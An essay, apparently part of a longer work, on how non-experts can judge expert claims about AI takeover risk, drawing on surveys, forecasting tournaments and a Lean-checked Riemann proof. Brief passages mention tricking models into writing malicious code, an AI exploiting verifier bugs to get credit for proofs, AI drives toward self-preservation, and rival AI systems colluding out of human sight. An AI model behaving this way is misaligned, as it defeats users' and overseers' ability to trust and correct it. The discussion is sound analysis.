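Most people know nothing about aeronautical engineering, but they can see that planes rarely crash. This gives them a reason to trust the profession, and therefore its licences. Particle physics has no such test, but Nguyen points out that nuclear engineers depend on its results, and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks morality and free jazz probably have neither a test of their own nor a link to a field that has one. High finance before the mortgage crash had both, but they were so obscure that for a while it worked much like a field with neither. Nguyen calls such a field a cognitive swamp.

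Outsiders can check some claims in AI safety. If a researcher says she can trick a model into writing malicious code, she can do it in front of an audience, and a security engineer can confirm that the code works. Claims about why the model did it are harder to test, but outsiders can watch tests of some of them. Someone who says she has found the part of a network that produces a certain behaviour can try to switch the behaviour off while other people watch.

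The claim that a future system will or won't escape human control comes much closer to meeting both conditions. Everyone would notice a takeover, but by then it would be too late for the test to be useful. If 2029 ends without a takeover, that will be only weak evidence against Christiano's 50% estimate. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given that outcome a probability of 99%, which is only about twice the probability Christiano gave it. His estimate also applies only if development goes as fast as possible.

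Nuclear engineers use particle physics to build reactors, so a working reactor is evidence that the physics is right. But nobody has to be right about AI takeover to build a chatbot. Working chatbots are good evidence that Christiano understood how to train models on people's ratings. They are much weaker evidence about his takeover forecast, or anyone else's. Results from smaller questions may gradually provide better evidence about these forecasts.

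Nguyen thinks experts can still be useful on an island, because someone who knows a little can recognise someone who knows more. For example, a student may notice that her adviser keeps making arguments that she later sees are better than her own. But she can do this only if her own judgement is already roughly sound. If it isn't, she may end up in what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. This can happen when a person uses her views to choose experts, relies on those experts to check the same views, and has no independent way to find out that she has gone wrong.

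A reader persuaded by an essay that an AI takeover is likely may then judge researchers partly by whether they have grasped its argument. Those who pass will mostly agree with her, so she becomes more confident and applies the test more strictly. A reader who starts out thinking the worry absurd can become more confident in the same way. This can happen even to careful, honest readers. The Alignment Forum's membership rule carries a similar risk, because existing members use their own sense of good work to choose new ones. The rule would preserve that sense whether it was sound or a shared mistake.

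An outsider can't easily avoid the problem of identifying experts by listening to everybody equally. Nguyen cites computer simulations by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner in which people did this. They moved towards the truth only if the more confident people were also more likely to be right, and otherwise the most entrenched beliefs prevailed.

### A proof that a computer could check

Nguyen also gives number theory as an example of a field whose results a novice can't judge, and says he can't tell a good proof from "mechanically generated garbage". In November 2026, a result in number theory appeared that outsiders could accept within a day. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it consisted of about 17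 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually by computer because there are so many steps.

The maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They established four things. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had carefully vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*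 (2026), Rubinstein describes running separate checks on his university's computers and publishing the scripts so that anyone can repeat them.

All these steps are necessary. Eight days before Alpöge's release, a post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), warned that Lean code written by an AI needs testing before anyone relies on it. Lean had contained a bug that affected its soundness, and an AI may exploit flaws to get credit for a proof. The post added that nobody had yet run the tests systematically on the Lean code that came with many of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI had released in October.

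Most people who believe the result haven't run the check themselves. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He is right, but this appeal requires much less trust than usual. It doesn't matter how well Alpöge argues or that he works for a company with an interest in the result. The result could be wrong only if many strangers using different software had all missed the same error, and any of their rivals could expose that error by running the check again.

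No one had to understand the proof first, either. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks show that the code proves the statement, but not how. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses. At about the same time, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

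The claim that a future AI system will be safe can't yet go through the same process. Mathematicians agree on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, whereas people who work on AI still disagree about what "safe" should cover. The hypothesis is also only about numbers, but a system's safety depends on what its users ask of it, what other software it can reach and how people respond when something goes wrong. A proof of safety would need assumptions about all of these, and a computer could check that the conclusion followed from the assumptions but not that the assumptions were true. A proof might still establish something narrower, such as that a program can never send data outside a particular machine if the hardware works as described. An outsider could then be confident in that statement while remaining unsure whether the system is safe.

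### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

Goldman concludes that novices can sometimes choose well, though their position is often daunting. Levy is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He accepts that all five kinds of evidence are relevant, but argues that a novice can't use them well when she most needs them.

Levy expects a well-prepared speaker to beat a real expert in a debate every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Asking third parties who the real experts are raises the same problem about the third parties. Credentials don't help because both sides of a lasting dispute have excellent ones. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported people who were spreading doubt about established science. Levy thinks agreement among experts, their interests and their track records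 are just as hard for a novice to interpret.

Levy compares the novice to an expert who makes judgments in someone else's field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. A specialist in the evolution of viruses does this when ruling on whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. If trained scientists are unreliable outside their own subject, a person with no training should be even less reliable. In Levy's view, people use credentials to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the people they employ, and someone who trusts different institutions will trust different people. Both are using the same criteria, so telling them to use the criteria more carefully won't help the one who started by trusting the wrong institutions.

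This argument is strong against the hope of settling a long dispute by looking people up, but weaker against more modest uses. Levy remarks that if a criterion could easily settle a dispute, people would already have used it. But this means that the disputes still running are the ones the criteria failed to settle, and we no longer notice the ones they settled. In the German television debate, a viewer could have learned in a few minutes that only one of the two men had done research on the question. Levy could reply that this viewer must already trust Wikipedia and the universities. That is true, but her trust in science can also rest on having seen planes fly and medicines work. Levy himself allows that a driver can judge a mechanic by whether the car runs.

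For AI safety, this gives an outsider reason to trust researchers about how to build and test models, and to ignore confident people who have never done either. It doesn't help her decide whether to believe Christiano or Kapoor and colleagues about AI takeover. Both sides have credentials she could quickly confirm, and neither side's visible successes bear closely on the question. Grundmann advises outsiders to trust members of the scientific community by default and then follow their consensus. That works badly here because much of the research happens outside universities and the specialists are divided.

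Levy would rather change the signals people receive than teach them to get better at spotting experts. When trade grew beyond people who knew each other, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so they came to rely on trade associations, stock exchanges and new laws. He wants similar mechanisms for knowledge, so that reliable sources reach more people and real experts are easier to notice than charlatans. He admits this will be hard without giving governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse. Rubinstein's published scripts are a small example that avoids this danger, because anyone can run them without approval. AI safety researchers could release more of their tests in the same form, at least for models that already exist.

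## Who are the candidates for expertise, and what does each group believe?

Journalists and governments that want an expert on AI safety mostly turn to four groups. Machine-learning researchers study how computers learn from data, the approach behind nearly all current AI. Safety specialists try to prevent AI from doing harm. A few pioneers are famous for inventing current AI's methods. Economists and other social scientists study the societies AI will change.

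The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, which helps in comparing these groups. People have *contributory* expertise in a field if they can do its work, and *interactional* expertise if they can discuss the work fluently with those who do it but couldn't do it themselves. Collins, for example, spent years among physicists who look for gravitational waves. He never did the physics, but when specialists compared his written answers to technical questions with a physicist's, most couldn't tell which were his. Interactional expertise takes much more than reading papers, because specialists rarely write down which results they distrust and why.

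An engineer who trains large models has contributory expertise in training models, but may have neither kind of expertise in how governments handle emergencies. Nobody has contributory expertise in AI takeover the way a surgeon has it in surgery, because nobody has faced a takeover and learned what works. Each group can offer only knowledge of related subjects.

### Machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers know how models learn and where they tend to fail. Few of them work mainly on safety, and they have no special training in how companies or governments would respond to a dangerous system. The best-known survey of their opinions is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The survey went out in October 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in one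 of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal), and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part.

Roughly half of these people estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half gave 5% or more. The mean was 16%, because some people gave very high figures. Headlines reported this as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, but "disempowerment" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. AI Impacts doesn't know how respondents divided their estimates between extinction and disempowerment.

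To test how much the wording mattered, AI Impacts randomly gave other respondents different versions of the question. One version asked only about catastrophes that happen because humans can't control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, double the original 5%, even though one kind of AI catastrophe can't be more likely than all kinds together. The doubling exaggerates the difference in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which could be due to chance. A version that asked about the next 100 years had a median of 5%.

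The effect was clearer when AI Impacts asked everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16% on the headline question. Assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, raise estimates of catastrophe, so the mean was probably lower because respondents also had to leave room for the good outcomes.

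Framing effects were much larger when AI Impacts asked about dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. When asked which year gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone, people put it 17 years away on average, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the average answer.

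The survey is therefore better evidence about what researchers think than about how large the risk is. Most respondents didn't dismiss the possibility of a catastrophe, but 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones. About 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more, yet 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

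### Did the survey exaggerate the worry?

Several researchers criticized the AI Impacts survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the point of view of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from donors close to effective altruism, who have long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

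Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes but not to the headline question, which doesn't include the assumption that such machines will exist. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because a respondent with no mechanism in mind may be reporting little more than general unease. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done any careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts agrees that the respondents' numbers are rough guesses.

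The other worry is that the people who answered may not be representative. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025) that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about extinction. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 each to give people without strong feelings a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which makes it unlikely that sceptics left in disgust.

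Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and only about 10% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed campaigners can't explain the result.

A weaker bias could still have moved the median. On the question that everyone answered, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, correcting for this would reduce the 58 in every 100 respondents to about 41 (58 ÷ 1.4), against 42 who gave lower figures, and the true median would fall just below 5%. Differences of this size do occur, and women, for instance, took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. But it is hard to believe that worried researchers were about twelve times as likely to take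 part, as they would have had to be if only one researcher in ten shared the worry.

The survey's age is now a more serious weakness. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, was still using the 2023 answers for comparison in November 2026. (Kauk put the headline question to 241 language models. They learned from human writing, probably including reports of this survey, so their answers can hardly count as a second opinion.)

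Researchers may have become more worried since 2023, when 35% told AI Impacts that they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly than it was. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how far opinion has moved.

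### Five per cent and three per cent

Another large survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), seems to contradict the one by AI Impacts. In the summer of 2024, the team, based at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a popular preprint server, including social scientists who study AI, and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the survey, and the final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

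The UCL team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Existential risk accounted for about 3%. The team deliberately didn't ask for probabilities, because they thought such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how uncertain those researchers are. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase.

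The 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, so the two figures don't conflict. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will cause a permanent catastrophe, but is certain that it will spread lies, might well write "misinformation" when asked for one worry. In the survey that produced the 5%, AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. When AI Impacts ranked the problems by how many people chose "extreme", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

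Someone who took a 5% chance of extinction seriously might still be expected to worry about it more than anything else, since 5% of the world's population is about 400 million people. Some respondents who didn't may have been thinking of a distant future, because the headline question had no deadline. Others may feel more strongly about harm they can already see, or may not really believe the number they wrote down. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, but the last one would mean that the 5% overstates what researchers believe.

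The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12% at most, since one answer could go into several categories. Adding up the categories for ways people might use AI badly in the same way gives nearly 25%. Researchers who worry most about losing control of AI are a minority on any count, though a larger one than the 3% suggests.

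One question about researchers' greatest worry isn't enough to support the larger claim that they see AI as a normal technology. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which usually means AI that can match humans at most kinds of thinking. Even among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others.

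AI Impacts considers its methods stronger because it had a higher response rate and checked for differences between those who answered and those who didn't. That seems right if the aim is to estimate what researchers in general believe. But the UCL team let people raise their own concerns, so it could learn about ones that a list of extinction questions would have missed, such as hype, which was the main worry for about 5% of its respondents.

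### What machine-learning researchers know about safety

People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know the arguments about its dangers. Severin Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by asking 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew certain terms. Most were academics, and about a tenth were safety researchers.

One of the terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract gives the impression that only 21% had heard of it. In fact, 21% knew it well or fairly well. The detailed results show how many people had never heard of each term or had heard of it and knew nothing more:

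| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same intermediate aims | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
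| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for predicting categories | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make the smallest average error on its data | 43% |

The last row is a reason for caution. People train most models by minimising the average error on a set of examples, so many of the 43% must have done it without knowing its textbook name. Respondents could also understand the safety ideas without knowing what specialists call them. Although 63% had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Field measured vocabulary, which is a small part of interactional expertise.

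Field also asked participants to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. They averaged 1.3 on the statement that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 2.9 for academics. Safety researchers were also the most inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI (3.6, against 2.4 for academics). This difference may explain some of the others, since people who expect current methods to stop short of AGI have less reason to fear what those methods will produce. The three groups' averages were closest, between 3.3 and 3.8, on whether advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that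 technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The figures for safety researchers seem to come from only seven people, since all nine averages are exact multiples of one-seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

People who knew the safety terms better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the correlation was weak. For instrumental convergence it was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also ran a small experiment in which each person read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three discussed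 the dangers of advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the hope that explaining the arguments would change sceptics' minds.

### Safety specialists

Safety specialists have spent the most time on the arguments about AI takeover, and many of them test models for dangerous behaviour. Those who study alignment can do work that most machine-learning researchers can't. In Field's small sample, they were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

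Surveys of AI safety researchers are hard to interpret because many entered the field already worried, and those who come to think the risk is tiny have less reason to stay. Similarly, most theologians believe in God, but many did so before they started studying theology. If safety specialists are more worried than other researchers, a survey taken at one time can't show whether they became worried by studying the risk or studied it because they were already worried.

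An audience at Harvard shows how large such a selection effect can be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question before it began. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023, though the audience had no obvious claim to know more. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the wording and answer format also differed and the surveys were more than two years apart.

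In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed attendees. They published the answers of 59 who agreed to it. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Although these specialists share most of their reading, their estimates varied widely. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%.

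The question covered every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, although most respondents presumably had AI in mind. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but doubted that disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

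When the organisers published the results, a critic who works in the field objected that they had mainly invited people from one cluster of like-minded groups, whose views represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Influential members of that cluster had also circulated memos urging more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 survey respondents said this danger deserved more effort. The organisers conceded that the guest list favoured people focused on existential risk. But they pointed out that attendees themselves had voted the memos up, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them.

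It's unclear whether a broader guest list would have raised or lowered the 25%. Another commenter named several groups that might be missing, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academics in machine learning. The campaigners would probably have raised the figure and the academics lowered it. The survey gives a fair idea of what one influential part of the field believed early in 2026, though opinions there may have changed since. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

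### The pioneers

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun did much of the early work on deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while in 2023 LeCun put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%.

Besides being famous, they were right about a central question in AI when most of their colleagues were wrong. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, points out that when the three began, most AI researchers were trying to build intelligence out of symbols and explicit rules. All three backed neural networks instead, and they persisted through a dry period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

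The post's author also questions how far this record applies to the future. Hinton says he came to neural networks by thinking about biology, but the author thinks they probably work for other reasons. The pioneers no longer know the latest models as well as the people who build them, and like almost everyone else they failed to foresee how fast AI would advance. A commenter disputes the point about biology, arguing that the pioneers imitated the brain because it is so capable, and that they did end up with capable networks.

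Hindsight makes it harder to tell how much of the pioneers' success came from good judgement. Many researchers of their generation followed a hunch about how to build AI, and people now remember the ones whose hunch proved right. Some of those would have succeeded by luck. The pioneers' conviction is more impressive because they persisted through the dry period, but researchers who persisted with failed ideas had conviction too.

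Part of Hinton's worry does rest on his expertise. According to the post, he became concerned about superintelligence while looking for a learning method more like the brain's. He realised that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, would work better than anything modelled on the brain. Few people are better placed to make that comparison, so it deserves weight as evidence that AI could become more capable than humans. But Hinton needs further arguments to conclude that humans couldn't control such a system, and on those he has much less of an advantage over other thoughtful people.

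LeCun's disagreement makes it even harder to rely on past achievement. His record is much the same as Hinton's and Bengio's, so an outsider can't use it to choose between them. A two-to-one majority doesn't help much with only three people. The forum post describes a friend of its author who dismissed the alignment researchers until Hinton spoke up. The author thinks the friend was right to listen but changed his mind too much, which seems fair. By coming forward, Hinton and Bengio refuted the claim that no leading expert in modern machine learning took the danger seriously, but they could still be wrong about its size.

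### The case for social scientists

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks the public is listening to the wrong people about AI. In a 2023 column, published in the Star Tribune and elsewhere, he compares AI researchers to the public health officials who dominated the discussion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those officials knew about disease, but closing schools also did harm that they hadn't been trained to weigh. Cowen fears the same mistake with AI. He hears predictions of doom from AI researchers but very little systematic comparison of costs and benefits, including the chance that AI could cure diseases or help prevent other disasters.

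His more original argument is that many AI systems built by competing companies might restrain one another, as human institutions do. Those institutions stay fairly safe partly because no single one controls everything and rivals watch each other. Cowen says that expertise in modelling such a system would take advanced knowledge of social and political science as well as of computing. The summary in the Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI* goes further and gives social and political scientists the task of creating these checks and balances.

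Cowen is clearly right about some questions. Hinton has no special knowledge of labour markets, and Cowen says that Hinton's remarks about unemployment made him trust Hinton's judgement less. But whether AI systems would restrain one another depends partly on how the systems work and are deployed. If they could communicate in ways that humans don't notice, or if most of them were copies of the same model, they might cooperate where human rivals wouldn't. A political scientist would need something close to interactional expertise in machine learning to judge this, and a machine-learning researcher would need the same in political science.

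In a longer version, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*, Cowen adds that national security specialists deal with dangerous risks all the time, and that he hadn't seen a flood of them resign to sound the alarm about AI. This is weak evidence, because specialists who thought the danger serious might do more about it by staying in government, and many may not have studied the question by 2023. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The estimate was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

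Cowen admits that his optimism comes largely from prior assumptions, such as that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intellectuals too easily talk themselves into expecting doom. His opponents start from other assumptions, for example that rival AI systems could easily coordinate. He asks who has the expertise to judge which assumptions are more realistic, and concedes that the question "isn't quite answerable". If he is right, social scientists don't have the answer either. Their claim to be heard rests on particular questions they know how to study, such as how quickly workers find new jobs.

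### Where the field ends

Survey designers had to decide who counted as an expert before they could collect opinions. Mitchell, who ignored her invitation from AI Impacts, complained that it had left out two conferences she called the top venues for AI ethics and fairness. The answers might have been different if researchers who publish there had taken part. Saeri, Graham and colleagues faced a similar choice when they recruited 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

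In philosophy, *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes three ways to define AI safety research. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to very large disasters, mainly from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to research that uses the methods of safety engineering, the discipline that finds hazards in things like machines and tries to make them less likely.

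Who counts as part of the field depends on the definition. Someone who shows that a hiring program discriminates against women counts under the Safety Conception but not the Catastrophic Conception. A philosopher who argues that very capable AI would tend to seek power counts under both, but not under the Engineering Conception, because the argument involves no engineering. An engineer who builds a detector for unusual inputs counts under the Safety and Engineering Conceptions, and under the Catastrophic Conception only if the work is meant to prevent a disaster.

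Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many people in the field define their subject by the Safety Conception but behave as if the Catastrophic one were true. They think this matters because the field's boundary affects who receives funding and whom governments consult. They argue for the Safety Conception because it explains what the field's very different projects have in common. They also argue that using it would probably reduce harm, since nobody could ignore useful research merely because the harm it addresses is too ordinary. They conclude that political discussions of AI safety should include people who study bias or privacy as well as people who study catastrophes.

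A narrow definition also distorts the evidence about what experts believe. If only people who work on catastrophes count as safety experts, nearly all of them will have considered catastrophes important enough to build a career on, and most of those surveyed will be worried. That result would follow largely from the definition. A broad definition avoids this problem but makes the label "AI safety expert" much less informative. Someone who has studied biased hiring programs for ten years may know no more about AI takeover than a physicist does, and a specialist in takeover may know nothing about employment law.

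The table below sets the main answers beside the questions that produced them.

| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | The same, but only through humans being unable to control AI | Median 10% |
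| AI researchers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that most worries you about AI | Existential risk 3%, malicious use 11% |
| Academics, industry staff and safety researchers (Field) | Are catastrophic risks from AI overstated? (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Academics 3.3, industry 3.6, safety researchers 1.6 |
| Safety leaders at a summit, February 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
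| Nuclear and biological risk specialists, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 2% |

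## Have the experts' predictions about AI come true?

Experience makes people better judges only under certain conditions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting experts' mistakes, while his colleague Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements. The environment must be regular enough that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An anaesthetist, for example, sees within minutes how a patient responds to a dose. A radiologist may never find out whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and so learns less from each case, but may feel just as confident.

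James Shanteau compared professions in *Competence in Experts* (1992). Weather forecasters, livestock judges and test pilots tended to judge well, while clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers tended to judge badly. The good judges mostly dealt with physical things rather than human behaviour. They also faced similar problems repeatedly and found out when they were wrong.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than giving every possible outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. People who drew on many ideas did better than people who explained everything with one, and famous experts did worse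 than obscure ones.

Tetlock later ran tournaments in which a small group of volunteers, the superforecasters, stayed accurate year after year. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, the project's best method of combining forecasts beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. The review says many people mistakenly credit that result to the superforecasters. It found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled generalists with experts. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

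Some work in AI safety meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Researchers who try to make a model misbehave know within minutes whether they have succeeded, and they can try again many times. People who forecast models' test scores learn within a year or two how accurate they were. Predicting how governments will respond to a dangerous model is much closer to what Tetlock's experts did. Nobody has had any feedback on whether humans can keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. According to *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for a new kind of forecasting tournament, debates about such risks tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh conflicting claims.

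### The tournament of 2022

If nobody can check a forecast about 2100, one alternative is to find people who predict well over a year or two and ask what they think about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that works with Tetlock, set out to do this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI. The other experts studied nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the two totals the wrong way round, but her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering.)

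Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts. The organisers paid prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The tournament's organizers couldn't pay anyone in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored higher for more accurate guesses. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting the event itself. Hadshar reports some evidence that the two skills are correlated over short periods, but nobody knows whether they are over eighty years.

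The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
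| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 5% in the AI Impacts survey or with Christiano's estimate of a takeover, because a future in which AI takes control but leaves most people alive wouldn't count as either event. The experts' figure for extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' medians as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, against 9% and 1% for the superforecasters.

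The groups differed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. A person can think AI is unlikely to kill everyone and still think the world spends too little on preventing it.

### Why nobody changed their mind

Participants argued for months, with money offered for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people search for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is reasonable evidence about the worried participants,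 but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

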